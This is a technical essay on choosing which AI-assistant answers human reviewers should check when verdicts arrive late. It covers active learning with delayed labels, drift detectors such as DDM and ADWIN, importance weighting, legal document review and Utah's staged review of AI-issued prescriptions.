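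Pham and colleagues tested the method on 12 streams: three synthetic, five made from standard datasets by adding gradual drift, and four existing benchmarks. The classifier used a window of 500 items. Delays ranged from 50 to 300 items, and budgets were 2%, 8% and 32%. They compared random selection with the variable threshold, the split strategy and probabilistic active learning, and ranked them all by accuracy.

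Probabilistic active learning had the best average rank without delay but the worst at long delays, where random selection had the best. The reason was visible on a simple stream with one input. Probabilistic active learning sent bursts of requests about one region until the first label from that region came back, and by then the labels for another region had expired. The two uncertainty strategies beat random selection only at the 2% budget. A small budget leaves fewer labels pending, which reduces the scope for duplicate requests. With a delay of 300 items, 6 labels are pending at a 2% budget and 96 at 32%. The company has 1,000 pending, so duplicates could be a bigger problem for it than in any of these tests.

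Forgetting and simulating improved all three active strategies. At a delay of 200 items and a budget of 8%, probabilistic active learning went from the worst average rank to the best. It worked better with bagging, and the uncertainty strategies worked better with fuzzy labels. The split strategy gained less because some of its choices are random. The method also helped when delays varied between 0 and 300 items, although the learner was still given each label's arrival time in advance. The results differed widely between streams, and average ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

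At delays of 250 and 300 items, the uncertainty strategies did better with forgetting alone than with the full method. Pham and colleagues attribute this to extra exploration, but the window length may be a simpler explanation. Once the delay reaches half the window, every label the learner has will expire before a newly requested label arrives. Forgetting then discards all of those labels, so the strategy chooses almost at random, and random selection was hard to beat at those delays.

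Delay may do less harm to strategies that choose items more randomly. *Para-active learning* (2013) analyses a strategy that queries each item with a calculated probability and weights the labels to compensate. It proves that delayed updates don't change the guarantee on the classifier's error, and that they hardly increase the number of labels needed if the delays aren't too long. However, those delays came from computers working in parallel, and the proof doesn't cover drift.

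### PRopagate: guessing from neighbours

Reviewers can rarely say in advance exactly when a verdict will arrive. Castellani and colleagues therefore developed PRopagate, which doesn't need to know the delay. For each pending item, it finds the three most similar labelled items in the current window and lets them vote on the missing label. The weight of each vote depends on how far apart in time the two items are:

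weight = exp(−λ(tᵢ − tⱼ)²)

Here tᵢ is the time of the pending item, tⱼ is the time of its neighbour and λ is 0.01. The method then updates the classifier with the real and guessed labels and calculates the utility of the next item.

If time is counted in items, these weights fall fast: 0.37 for a gap of 10 items, 0.018 for 20 and 0.0001 for 30. Suppose two neighbours from about 30 items earlier have the label "right", and one from 20 items earlier has the label "wrong". The weighted vote is then about 74 to 1 for "wrong". So the most recent of the three neighbours will usually decide the guess, even though the method is a weighted majority vote.

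Castellani and colleagues tested PRopagate on nine streams, most of them with drift introduced halfway through, and repeated each test 50 times. They compared it with forgetting and simulating, using bagging and giving that method the true average delay. PRopagate was more accurate with the same query strategy at budgets of both 5% and 25%, and it did best in combination with probabilistic active learning. At 25%, it came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on every label on three of the streams. (These results are for a constant budget. They also tried raising the budget after a drift detector had found a change.)

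Forgetting and simulating lost 0.87% accuracy on average (95% interval 0.21% to 2.15%) when it assumed the wrong delay. This loss is small, so a rough estimate of the delay may be good enough. Castellani and colleagues think PRopagate has an advantage because it relies on the most recent labels, whereas the older method relies on a classifier that drift may have made obsolete. The small loss also suggests that avoiding wrong assumptions about delay isn't the main source of that advantage.

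Guesses from neighbours can still be wrong. When the voucher scheme starts, no voucher answer has a verdict, so the three nearest neighbours are answers about other topics. If all three are "right", PRopagate labels the pending voucher answers "right" too. This stops the duplicate requests but also makes the classifier confident about a topic that no reviewer has looked at.

Wang, You and colleagues (2026) limit this kind of damage in *DT-GOL* by using two learners. One trains only on true labels, however late they arrive. The other is temporary and trains on guessed labels with probabilities attached, so that it can adapt sooner. They target what they call the blind adaptation zone, the period after a change when all arriving labels still describe the old situation. With a delay of 500 items and a change at item 5,000, this zone lasts until item 5,500. They report that the method outperformed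 earlier ones, especially under drift. But they assume that every item eventually gets a label, so the method doesn't choose which items to query.

### What a review queue can use

A company can avoid most duplicate reviews without a classifier. It needs a list of pending reviews that records each answer's topic, the version of the assistant that produced it and the date the verdict is due. Before sending another answer to reviewers, the company counts the pending reviews and recent verdicts on similar answers, and holds the answer back if the count has reached a limit. In the example, a limit of 20 for voucher answers frees 980 of the 1,000 reviews for other topics.

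The limit shouldn't be much lower than that, because an LLM can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Even if all 20 verdicts are "right", the error rate on voucher answers could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The rule skips reviews from which the company would learn little, but some of them would have caught wrong voucher answers, which now reach users unchecked.

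The company can also reconsider reviews it has already requested. *When Does Oversampling Help?* points out that other labels may arrive and train the model while an item waits for its own. If the first 20 voucher verdicts agree, the company can cancel the voucher reviews that nobody has started.

A simpler form of forgetting applies here because the company knows the dates of its own changes. If it plans to rewrite the instructions on day 10, a review requested on day 7 and returned on day 12 will cover the old version, so the company can decide on day 7 whether the review is worth requesting. It can't do this for changes it doesn't know about, such as a provider's unannounced update.

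Simulated labels and neighbour votes affect the choice of items only through a classifier that trains on the labels. A fixed score doesn't change in response to verdicts, real or simulated, so a company that selects answers with one needs a limit on similar answers even more. A company that retrains its score on verdicts can use either method, but it should store the guessed labels separately so that nobody later mistakes them for a reviewer's judgement.

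## Detecting and correcting for drift when recent labels are missing

Pham and colleagues' method discounts old labels whether or not anything has changed. Other stream learners adapt only after detecting a change. Gama, Medas and colleagues drew this distinction in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), where they described the first kind as learners that adapt at regular intervals.

### Forgetting all the time or waiting for an alarm

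A sliding window is the simplest form of continuous forgetting, and its length is a compromise between adapting quickly and estimating precisely. Suppose the company releases a new version of its assistant on day 1, so the first verdicts on it arrive on day 6. If the company estimates its error rate from the verdicts received in the last 30 days, half of them still concern the old version on day 20. If it uses only those received in the last five days, all of them concern the new version by day 10, but the estimate is noisier because it uses 1,000 verdicts instead of 6,000.

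A detector lets the learner keep a long history while nothing changes and discard it after an alarm, but retraining on a fixed schedule can work better in practice. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three rules for retraining a model: on fixed dates, when the recent error rate crosses a threshold, and when a detector called ADWIN (explained below) raises an alarm. The 3,933 runs covered artificial data, network intrusions and loan defaults. For models that didn't learn between retrainings, fixed dates beat both kinds of alarm after abrupt and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. The alarms did better only when the source kept switching between two states. For models that also learned from each label as it arrived, the choice of rule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons.

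The error-threshold alarm reacted to noise and wasted most of its retraining budget before the drift began, while the ADWIN alarm tended to miss gradual drift and left much of its budget unused. Dasari's learner received every label immediately, so the only delays came from training and deploying the new model. Late labels would slow both alarms further but wouldn't change when scheduled retraining happens.

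### Detectors that follow the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) of Gama and colleagues follows the share p of predictions that turn out to be wrong. After i labels, the standard error of that share is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. The learner then trains a new model using only the items since the warning. In tests with immediate labels, a neural network's final error on one artificial stream was 0.2% with DDM and 35.1% without it.

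Suppose the company's reviewers have checked 1,000 random answers and found 20 wrong. Then p is 0.02 and s is 0.0044, which puts the warning level at 0.029 and the alarm level at 0.033. If the error rate jumps to 5% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 170 more verdicts and the alarm after about 420. If reviewers had checked 10,000 answers before the jump, the alarm would take about 1,000 more verdicts, because p averages all verdicts and each new one would change it less.

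ADWIN (adaptive windowing), from Bifet and Gavaldà's *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007), avoids this dilution by adjusting the length of its window to the rate of change in the data. It splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often it raises false alarms and misses changes.

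Small changes take many labels to detect. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the number of labels that ADWIN needs after a change grows with the inverse square of the change in the error rate. A rise from 2% to 3% therefore takes about nine times as many labels to detect as a rise from 2% to 5%.

Each detector also has its own weakness. In the benchmark in *What Changed?* (2026), DDM missed only 5% of drifts but had a false-alarm rate of 65% and gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 18% but missed 60% of the drifts in one group of streams. Error-based detectors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. The filing season could set off such an alarm even though the old verdicts on tax answers would still be valid.

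Late and scarce labels make drift harder to detect. Castellani and colleagues tested ADWIN on labels that an active learner had requested, and scored it on whether and how soon it detected a change. On the one dataset for which they report this score, ADWIN did well only with labeling budgets above 25% and delays below 200 items. Otherwise it missed the drift or detected it only after the classifier had recovered.

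The 25% figure doesn't carry over directly to the company. That stream had 4,000 items, so a 25% budget meant 1,000 labels in total, which the company gets in five days. A detector needs enough labels from after the change, and their share of all items matters less. The delay is harder to get around, because no error-based detector can react to a change until the first label from after the change arrives.

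The detector also needs labels from unflagged answers as well as flagged ones. Prati and de Faria note that DDM and ADWIN calculate their statistics only from items whose labels have arrived. If the company reviews only flagged answers, either detector will measure the error rate among those answers, which may stay the same while the overall rate rises.

### Detectors that follow the inputs

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes monitoring performance as impractical when labels take a long time to arrive. Inputs are available immediately, so many detectors compare recent inputs with earlier ones. Castellani and colleagues switched to a detector of this kind, which uses the Hellinger distance. In its usual form, this distance compares the shares p_k and q_k of earlier and recent items that fall into each category k:

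H = √(1 − Σ √(p_k q_k))

H is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no category contains items from both periods.

When the filing season begins, the share of tax questions rises from 10% to 20%. The Hellinger distance between the old and new mix is

√(1 − √(0.1 × 0.2) − √(0.9 × 0.8)) = 0.10

Two ordinary days with 10,000 questions each would typically differ by about 0.005, so the company could detect the filing season on its first day without any verdicts.

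If the legislature changes a deduction and users keep asking the same questions, the distance stays at around 0.005. A better measure of distance wouldn't help, because anything a detector calculates from inputs alone depends only on P(X). If P(X) stays the same, the detector's readings will look the same, whatever happens to P(y | X). This also applies to a fixed model's confidence scores, which are calculated from the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise concludes that a detector without labels can find input drift, or real drift that comes with a change in inputs, but not real drift alone.

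In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked the loans' features and a model's scores, prediction entropy and confidence. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and outcomes, none of the four monitors moved. This result was guaranteed because the monitors use only features and model outputs, so it illustrates the limit rather than providing new evidence for it.

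Castellani and colleagues found that their input-based method detected drift promptly, but their tests favoured it. In most of their streams, they created drift by gradually corrupting the most informative input features, which a method that compares inputs should detect. These tests don't show that it would detect a change in the law.

Input-based detectors also raise alarms for harmless changes. In a set of 590,000 card transactions that Dasari examined, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly between the first and second half, but models did not consistently perform worse. With that much data, even tiny shifts are statistically significant.

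Some methods therefore look only for changes that are likely to matter. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) counts how many items fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. On ten datasets, this method gave far fewer false alarms than comparing features did, and it performed about as well as a detector that had every label.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models. They sample many slightly different versions of a model's predictions and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. They do this for many samples of ordinary data, and the method raises an alarm if the highest rate on new data exceeds almost all of these rates. They prove that the method detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, but only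 under assumptions about the change. Like counting uncertain items, the method cannot detect pure real drift.

Input-based detectors can be more useful for an AI assistant than for a classifier, because the company can compare answers as well as questions. If a provider updates the model without notice, the answers may become longer or change format, which the company could notice the same day. It would still need verdicts to tell whether the new answers were worse.

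### Reweighting old verdicts

If the inputs have changed, the company can adjust its old verdicts instead of waiting for new ones. This is called importance weighting. Each old verdict on an item of kind x gets the weight

w(x) = p_now(x) / p_then(x)

where p_then(x) is the share of such items when the company collected the verdicts and p_now(x) is their share today. If e(x) is the error rate for items of kind x, today's overall error rate is

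Σ p_now(x) e(x) = Σ p_then(x) w(x) e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old items, which have verdicts. Suppose reviewers checked 1,000 random answers just before the filing season, and the share of tax questions then doubled:

| | Old verdicts | Wrong | Weight | Wrong after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 100 | 11 | 0.20/0.10 = 2 | 22 |
| Everything else | 900 | 9 | 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 | 8 |
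| Total | 1,000 | 20 | | 30 |

The weighted error rate is 3%, which is correct, and the company gets it five days before the first verdict from the filing season.

The calculation assumes that e(x) has not changed since reviewers gave the old verdicts, which is false under real drift. If the law changes while the mix of questions stays the same, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%, although the true rate is now 3%. If the law changes just as the filing season begins, the true rate is 5% (420 wrong tax answers and 80 others), but the estimate is 3%. So the fourth premise, that late verdicts can be corrected to describe the present, holds for input drift but not for real drift.

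If the error rate in fresh verdicts is close to the weighted estimate of 3%, the change in questions is enough to explain the rise. If it is 5%, something else has changed too. *What Changed?* proposes a monitor that uses a similar approach to separate the two kinds of drift. The monitor identified the type of change correctly throughout the paper's benchmark, but it took longer to raise an alarm.

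Even under pure input drift, the weights can become too large to be useful. Suppose a topic grows from 0.1% of questions to 5%. The 1,000 old verdicts probably include only one on that topic, and it gets a weight of 50. The 1,000 verdicts are then only about as informative as 294 equally weighted ones. Wang, You and colleagues also warn that importance weights become unstable in irregular streams. For an entirely new topic, such as the voucher scheme, p_then(x) is zero and no weight can make up for the missing verdicts.

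### Raising the review budget after an alarm

Labels are especially useful just after a change, so a learner can request more of them then and fewer later. Castellani and colleagues raise the budget from b to b_high after an alarm, then lower it to b_low until the learner has repaid the extra labels. Over a period of T items that begins with a high phase of a items, the total must equal what a constant budget would have allowed:

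b_high × a + b_low × (T − a) = b × T

Solving for a gives

a = T × (b − b_low)/(b_high − b_low)

With b = 10%, b_high = 40%, b_low = 5% and T = 1,000, the high phase lasts 1,000 × 5/35, or about 143 items. In that phase the learner requests about 57 labels, compared with 14 under a constant budget. It requests another 43 over the remaining 857 items, for a total of 100.

This schedule improved accuracy significantly in the researchers' tests, with the same total number of labels. Of the combinations they tried, the best was to quadruple the usual budget and then drop to half of it. But most of their test streams had only one abrupt drift, and they say it is unclear how the schedule would work if several changes came close together. The learner would have only half its usual budget if a second change came during the low phase, or if a real change came soon after a false alarm.

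Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, criticise the repayment because it makes the learner less flexible. Their method raises the budget for a set time after an alarm, then returns it to normal. On seven artificial and seven real streams, they report better results than existing strategies with a similar or smaller number of labels. They also point out that the most useful items for detecting a change aren't necessarily the most useful for training a classifier.

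Delay weakens both schedules. If labels take 200 items to arrive, the high phase of 143 items ends before the learner receives the first label it requested after the alarm. The learner therefore has to choose all 57 items without feedback, so it may request many near-duplicates.

A company also can't raise its review budget as easily as a program can. Quadrupling it from 200 to 800 reviews a day would require overtime or borrowed staff, so it is easier to keep the 200 reviews and change which answers they cover.

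Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, choose when to request labels without using a drift alarm. They study image classifiers that keep adjusting to unlabelled images after deployment. Images arrive in batches, and the learner can request one label from some of the batches. To pace its spending, it calculates a "budget debt":

d = r × t − u

Here r is the planned number of labels per batch, t is the number of batches so far, and u is the number of labels already requested. If the plan is one label for every two batches and the learner has requested 40 labels after 100 batches, the debt is 10, so the learner lowers its threshold for requesting another label.

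Unlike uncertainty sampling, the method of Huzaifa and colleagues favors batches with many confident predictions. They reason that a correction helps more once the model has roughly adapted to the new images. Within a chosen batch, the method requests a label for the image whose prediction has moved furthest from a running average of earlier versions of the model. With one label for every two batches, choosing batches this way reduced the error rate on a set of distorted images by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points compared with spreading the labels evenly. The method tended to request more labels early in the stream, when the images were new to the model.

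Late labels sometimes undid these gains. With a delay of 200 batches, one model's error rate rose from 58.0% to 93.0%. It was still 89.9% when labels were spread evenly, so using labels early wasn't the main cause. A different model's error rate on the same images rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%. Old labels can therefore be much worse than none, but this seems to depend heavily on the model.

### Comparing the delay with the speed of drift

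A five-day delay matters less if the source takes months to change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* expresses this as a ratio:

ρ = label delay / duration of the drift

The paper treats a label delay that is 0.25 times the length of the change as safe, because most labels arrive before the new situation has replaced the old one. At a ratio of 1, the labels describe a mixture of the two situations, and at 2, the old situation is gone before its labels arrive. If the company's users change their habits over 20 days, a five-day delay gives a ratio of 0.25. If a new model version replaces the old one overnight, any delay is unsafe.

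The evidence for this ratio is weaker than the reasoning behind it. On artificial streams, predictions got worse as the ratio rose. But the paper tested abrupt and gradual drift with the same delays, of 2,500 to 20,000 items, and found no clear difference between the two kinds of drift. A delay of 2,500 items gives a ratio of 0.25 for the gradual drift and 2,500 for the abrupt one, so the results should have differed a lot if the ratio were what mattered. The length of the delay alone explains the results about as well.

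The number of drifts is also a poor guide to how much label delay matters. ADWIN detected 74 drifts in a stream of insect recordings, where delay made almost no difference. It detected 45 in a stream of forest types, where several methods lost more than half of their score when labels were delayed by 1% of the stream. The paper attributes this to the forest drifts changing the right answers more. A company could likewise estimate how many answers a change is likely to affect, as well as how often changes occur.

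### An update that adds 300 wrong answers a day

Suppose the version released on day 1 gives 300 more wrong answers a day, and the automatic score flags none of them. The 500 flagged answers still include 100 wrong ones, but the 9,500 unflagged answers include 400 instead of 100. The overall error rate rises from 2% to 5%.

If all 200 daily reviews go to flagged answers, reviewers find 40 errors a day both before and after the update, so DDM and ADWIN would detect no change in the reviewers' verdicts. A detector that compares users' questions would also miss the update, because the questions haven't changed. The share of flagged answers also stays at 5%. Reweighting doesn't help, because the same questions are now more likely to get wrong answers.

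Now suppose the company uses 50 of its 200 daily reviews for random unflagged answers. Reviewers then find about 10 fewer flagged errors a day. In five days of random reviews, they can expect to find 2.6 errors before the update and 10.5 after it. An alarm set at seven errors has about a 2% chance of going off falsely in any five-day period and a 90% chance of detecting this update. The verdicts on answers from days 1 to 5 are all back on day 10, and by the end of that day the update has produced 3,000 extra wrong answers.

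The company would have slightly more than one false alarm a year if it counted verdicts in separate five-day periods. Recounting the last five days' verdicts every evening would give it a 60% chance of an alarm by day 8, but also more false alarms.

The company has an advantage over a stream learner because it knows when it releases a new version. It can use all 200 reviews on release day to check random unflagged answers. Reviewers can expect to find 2.1 errors if the update is harmless and 8.4 if it adds 300 wrong answers a day. An alarm set to go off at six or more errors has about a 2% chance of going off after the harmless update and an 84% chance after the harmful one. All the verdicts are back on day 6, by which time the harmful update has added 1,800 wrong answers.

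| Reviews | Expected finds without the update's errors | Expected finds with them | Alarm at | Chance of detection | Day of alarm | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged answers a day | 40 a day | 40 a day | None possible | None | Never | No limit |
| 50 random unflagged answers a day | 2.6 in five days | 10.5 in five days | 7 | 90% | Day 10 | 3,000 |
| 200 random unflagged answers on release day | 2.1 | 8.4 | 6 | 84% | Day 6 | 1,800 |

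The release-day check detects the update four days and 1,200 wrong answers sooner. It takes the place of one day of flagged reviews, which would have found 40 errors. If the company then returns to 50 random reviews a day, it can still detect the update in the 16% of cases where the first check misses it.

Most of the six days is spent waiting for verdicts, so getting them faster would help more than additional reviews. If reviewers checked release-day answers first and returned their verdicts the next day, the alarm would sound on day 2, after 600 extra wrong answers. Smaller problems are much harder to detect. If the update added 100 wrong answers a day instead of 300, the release-day check would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the problem.

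The company must also decide what to do after an alarm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors mostly assumes the next step is to retrain the model. Retraining would require new labels, which take another five days. Going back to the previous version stops the extra errors immediately, if the company can still run it.

A change in the law usually has a known date too, so the company could plan extra reviews of tax answers for that day. It still needs some random reviews every day to catch changes that come without warning.

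## Learning, catching errors and measuring as different purposes of review

A company can want verdicts for at least three purposes. Learning means using them to improve the assistant or the score that flags its answers. Catching errors means finding wrong answers in time to stop or correct them. Measuring means estimating how often the assistant is wrong. The first premise in the case for borrowing was that a verdict serves the same purpose as a training label. If that is right, the same 200 answers should be about equally good for all three purposes.

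### One review and three candidates

Suppose the company has one review left and can spend it on any of these answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Holiday opening hours | Tax deadline | Password reset |
| Chance of being wrong | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Cost to the user if wrong | $1 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Similar answers a day | 100 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Learning: entropy of the verdict | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits |
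| Catching errors: expected cost | $0.50 | $950 | $0.20 |
| Measuring: share of 200 reviews | 15 | 1 | 184 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A for learning, because the verdict on it is the hardest to predict. B is by far the best choice for catching errors. The company should mostly review answers like C for measuring. The last row uses a standard sampling rule, which allocates reviews to each kind of answer in proportion to the number of such answers times √(p(1 − p)), where p is their error rate. Password answers are rarely wrong, but there are so many of them that a small mistake in their estimated error rate would distort the overall estimate.

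The learning row depends on the query strategy. If the company multiplied entropy by the number of similar answers, as density methods do, C would come first, and the rankings for learning and measuring would match. But the company probably has hundreds of verdicts on password answers already, so one more would improve the score very little. Only the ranking for catching errors depends on how much an error harms the user, which none of the usual measures of uncertainty include.

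### Finding and learning in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar choice in lawsuits, where one side often has to find nearly all the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands. A classifier can help that side's reviewers decide what to read. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared two ways of using a classifier in eight simulated reviews, in which between 0.25% and 3.9% of the documents were relevant.

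Both methods began with 1,000 documents from a keyword search and trained a classifier on the reviewers' verdicts. The first method then sent reviewers the 1,000 documents most likely to be relevant, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The second sent them the 1,000 documents the classifier was least certain about. Once the classifier had trained for long enough, reviewers read the documents it ranked as likely to be relevant.

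Picking the documents most likely to be relevant generally found more relevant ones for the same number of reviews than picking the most uncertain ones. The second method did as well only if training stopped at the ideal moment, which the lawyers couldn't know in advance. In four of the simulated reviews, which used a collection of 723,537 documents, the first method found 75% of the relevant documents within 6,000 to 11,000 reviews (Cormack and Grossman, 2015, *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*).

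*On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) qualifies this result. It found that a separate training phase lowers the total cost in several cases where verdicts cost more during training than afterwards, as they might if senior lawyers gave the training verdicts. Even in reviews with two phases, picking the documents most likely to be relevant was usually the cheaper way to train. Uncertainty sampling was cheaper only on the largest collection, and only when training verdicts were especially expensive. Without a second phase, uncertainty sampling always did poorly, because there were no later savings to offset the cost of training.

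Reviewing for learning therefore means catching fewer errors now in order to catch more later, and drift limits how long the company has to make up the difference. Suppose the company uses 50 of its 200 daily reviews for learning for ten days, and those reviews happen to find no errors. Reviews of flagged answers usually find errors 20% of the time, so the company misses 100 errors it would have caught. The last verdicts arrive on day 15, and from day 16 the retrained score lets 200 reviews find 50 errors a day instead of 40. The company makes up the 100 missed errors by the end of day 25. If a new version of the assistant makes the score obsolete on day 21, the company has made up only 50.

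The comparison with legal review isn't exact, because lawyers work through a fixed collection and can return to a document later. An answer that the company doesn't review today has already reached its user.

### Review value

Park and colleagues propose a formula for choosing answers when the purpose is to reduce harm:

review value = (r × c × h) / q

Here r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could repair it, h is the impact of the error and q is the cost of the review. The value of c is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One reflects whether the evidence contains the correct information, and the other reflects whether there is one clear correction.

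For a wrong number that a reviewer can look up in a table, both numbers are 1, so c is 1. For a scope distortion, where an answer applies a finding more widely than the evidence allows, both are 0.3, so c is 0.09. Suppose one answer has a 90% risk of a scope distortion with an impact of 2, and another has a 50% risk of a wrong number with an impact of 1. If both take the same effort to review, their review values are 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16 and 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.50. Ranking by review value therefore puts the second answer ahead of the first, the reverse of ranking by risk alone.

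Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers based on public questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They planted errors in 360 of the answers and allowed 144 reviews, enough for 20% of the answers. Even if every review went to a wrong answer, 60% of the wrong answers would go unreviewed.

| | Risk only | Review value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers not reviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
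| Share of wrong answers not repaired | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Share not reviewed, weighted by impact | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The two queues caught almost the same number of wrong answers, but the review-value queue caught about 102 that reviewers could repair, compared with about 43 for the risk-only queue. It did so by favouring errors that were easy to fix, and it therefore left more of the serious ones unreviewed. The breakdown for one run shows which errors it preferred:

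| Error type | Repairability | Impact | Wrong answers | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 | 56 |
| Reversed direction (such as "rose" for "fell") | 0.81 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 60 | 13 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 120 | 45 |
| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 60 | 0 |

No reviewer saw any of the 60 scope distortions. If an assistant often overstated what its evidence shows, a company using this queue might never find out.

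The improvement in repairs comes partly from the test's design. The repairability values used for ranking and the rules for counting a repair both depend on the type of error, and under those rules a scope distortion or a wrong conclusion is never repairable. Park and colleagues set the values by hand. When they raised both components of repairability by 0.2, the share of errors left unrepaired rose to 0.888, slightly worse than ranking by risk alone. Half the answers in the main test were wrong, far more than the company's 2%. With 5% wrong, the advantage was smaller but remained, and the share left unrepaired was 0.551 compared with 0.632.

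The test also counts only corrections. A reviewer who can't repair an answer may still be able to withhold it, and in that case the impact-weighted figures, on which the risk-only queue did better, are more relevant. So before adopting the formula, a company needs to know whether its reviewers can withhold wrong answers. If they can, repairability should have much less weight.

### Review before and after release

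The formula also leaves out delay. Suppose the company holds back 200 flagged answers a day until their verdicts arrive. It stops all 40 wrong ones, but 160 users wait five days for a correct answer. In the running example, users see every answer immediately, so a verdict can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. If users act on 70% of wrong answers within five days, a correction comes in time for only 12 of the 40.

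The company could therefore multiply the value of a review by the chance that the verdict will arrive in time. Suppose a tax answer and a refund answer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error in either would cost the user $100. If the user won't file the tax return for three weeks, a verdict after five days can still prevent the full expected loss of $20. If there is only a 10% chance that the user will wait five days before acting on the refund answer, reviewing it is worth $2.

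Review can serve learning and measuring even when the answer can no longer be reversed. A verdict on the refund answer can still train the score, and it counts towards the error rate for the day the assistant gave the answer. Delay reduces the verdict's value mainly when something has changed in the meantime.

In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, physicians review some prescriptions before release and others afterwards. Nolla Health's AI chooses skin treatments for adults from a preapproved list. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which runs up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a sample.

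Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third.

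In the first stage, physicians can stop any error they recognise. In the second, the patient may already have started the treatment, but a physician can still end it early. Reviewing this late seems reasonable for acne creams, where a few days of the wrong treatment will rarely do lasting damage, but it would be a poor way to catch a dangerous dose of a heart drug. In the third stage, a 10% sample will leave out nine out of ten wrong prescriptions, so it is mainly useful for measuring.

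ABC News reports that physicians will also review every case involving a side effect or an escalation. Those reviews serve to catch errors. Nolla should count these cases separately when it estimates its overall error rate, because they are more likely than others to involve a mistake.

The first two stages also measure the system. According to ABC News, moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Suppose the first stage produces 100 prescriptions. A system that agrees with physicians 96% of the time in the long run would have a 79% chance of reaching 95 agreements, and one that agrees 92% of the time would have an 18% chance. The test for serious adverse events is weaker, because seeing none in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% (at 95% confidence).

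Measuring is also one of the state's aims. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to twelve months, lets Nolla share anonymised patient data with outside auditors for statistical validation, and states that the permission is not an endorsement. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a second pilot in the state follows a similar sequence, in which the first 250 requests are reviewed before release, the next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and then a random sample is reviewed each month.

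These stages work well if the system stays the same. If Nolla changed its model in the third stage, the agreement rate from the first 100 patients would describe the old model, and a small monthly sample could take a long time to reveal a problem. Nolla could instead send the new version back to the first stage.

### How far the purposes overlap

A defender of the first premise could reply that the purposes overlap, because every error that reviewers catch also helps train the score. In the likeliest-first method of legal review, for example, each batch of documents needs to be read anyway, and also becomes training data for choosing the next batch.

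The overlap may be even greater when errors are rare. With two possible verdicts, uncertainty peaks at a 50% chance of error. If the score never goes above that, the most uncertain answers are also the most likely to be wrong, so uncertainty sampling and a risk-only queue pick exactly the same ones. In the running example, even flagged answers have only a 20% chance of being wrong on average. (This assumes that the score is roughly right about the chances.)

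There is also some evidence that likely errors make good training examples when errors are rare. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier comparison by Lewis and Gale, which found that picking documents likely to be relevant generally worked better than uncertainty sampling when few documents were relevant, and that uncertainty sampling worked better when many were.

Once the company understands a type of error, reviewing more examples can still catch errors but adds little to learning. Suppose 20 verdicts have shown that the assistant gets every voucher question wrong. Another verdict would barely improve the score, but the next 300 users who ask about vouchers will still get a wrong answer. The company should correct or block voucher answers as a group rather than keep reviewing them one by one.

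Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show mathematically why predictable errors need little human input when the aim is a good estimate. They study decisions that combine several judgements, such as the originality and clarity of a scientific paper. An AI rates every aspect, and people rate only a few. Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

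value = (effect on the final decision)² × (variation in human ratings that the AI ratings don't explain)

If the AI rates every paper two points too high for clarity, the second factor is zero, because subtracting two points corrects every rating. If the AI gives every paper the same rating for rigour while human ratings vary widely, asking a person is worthwhile, even if the AI's rating is right on average.

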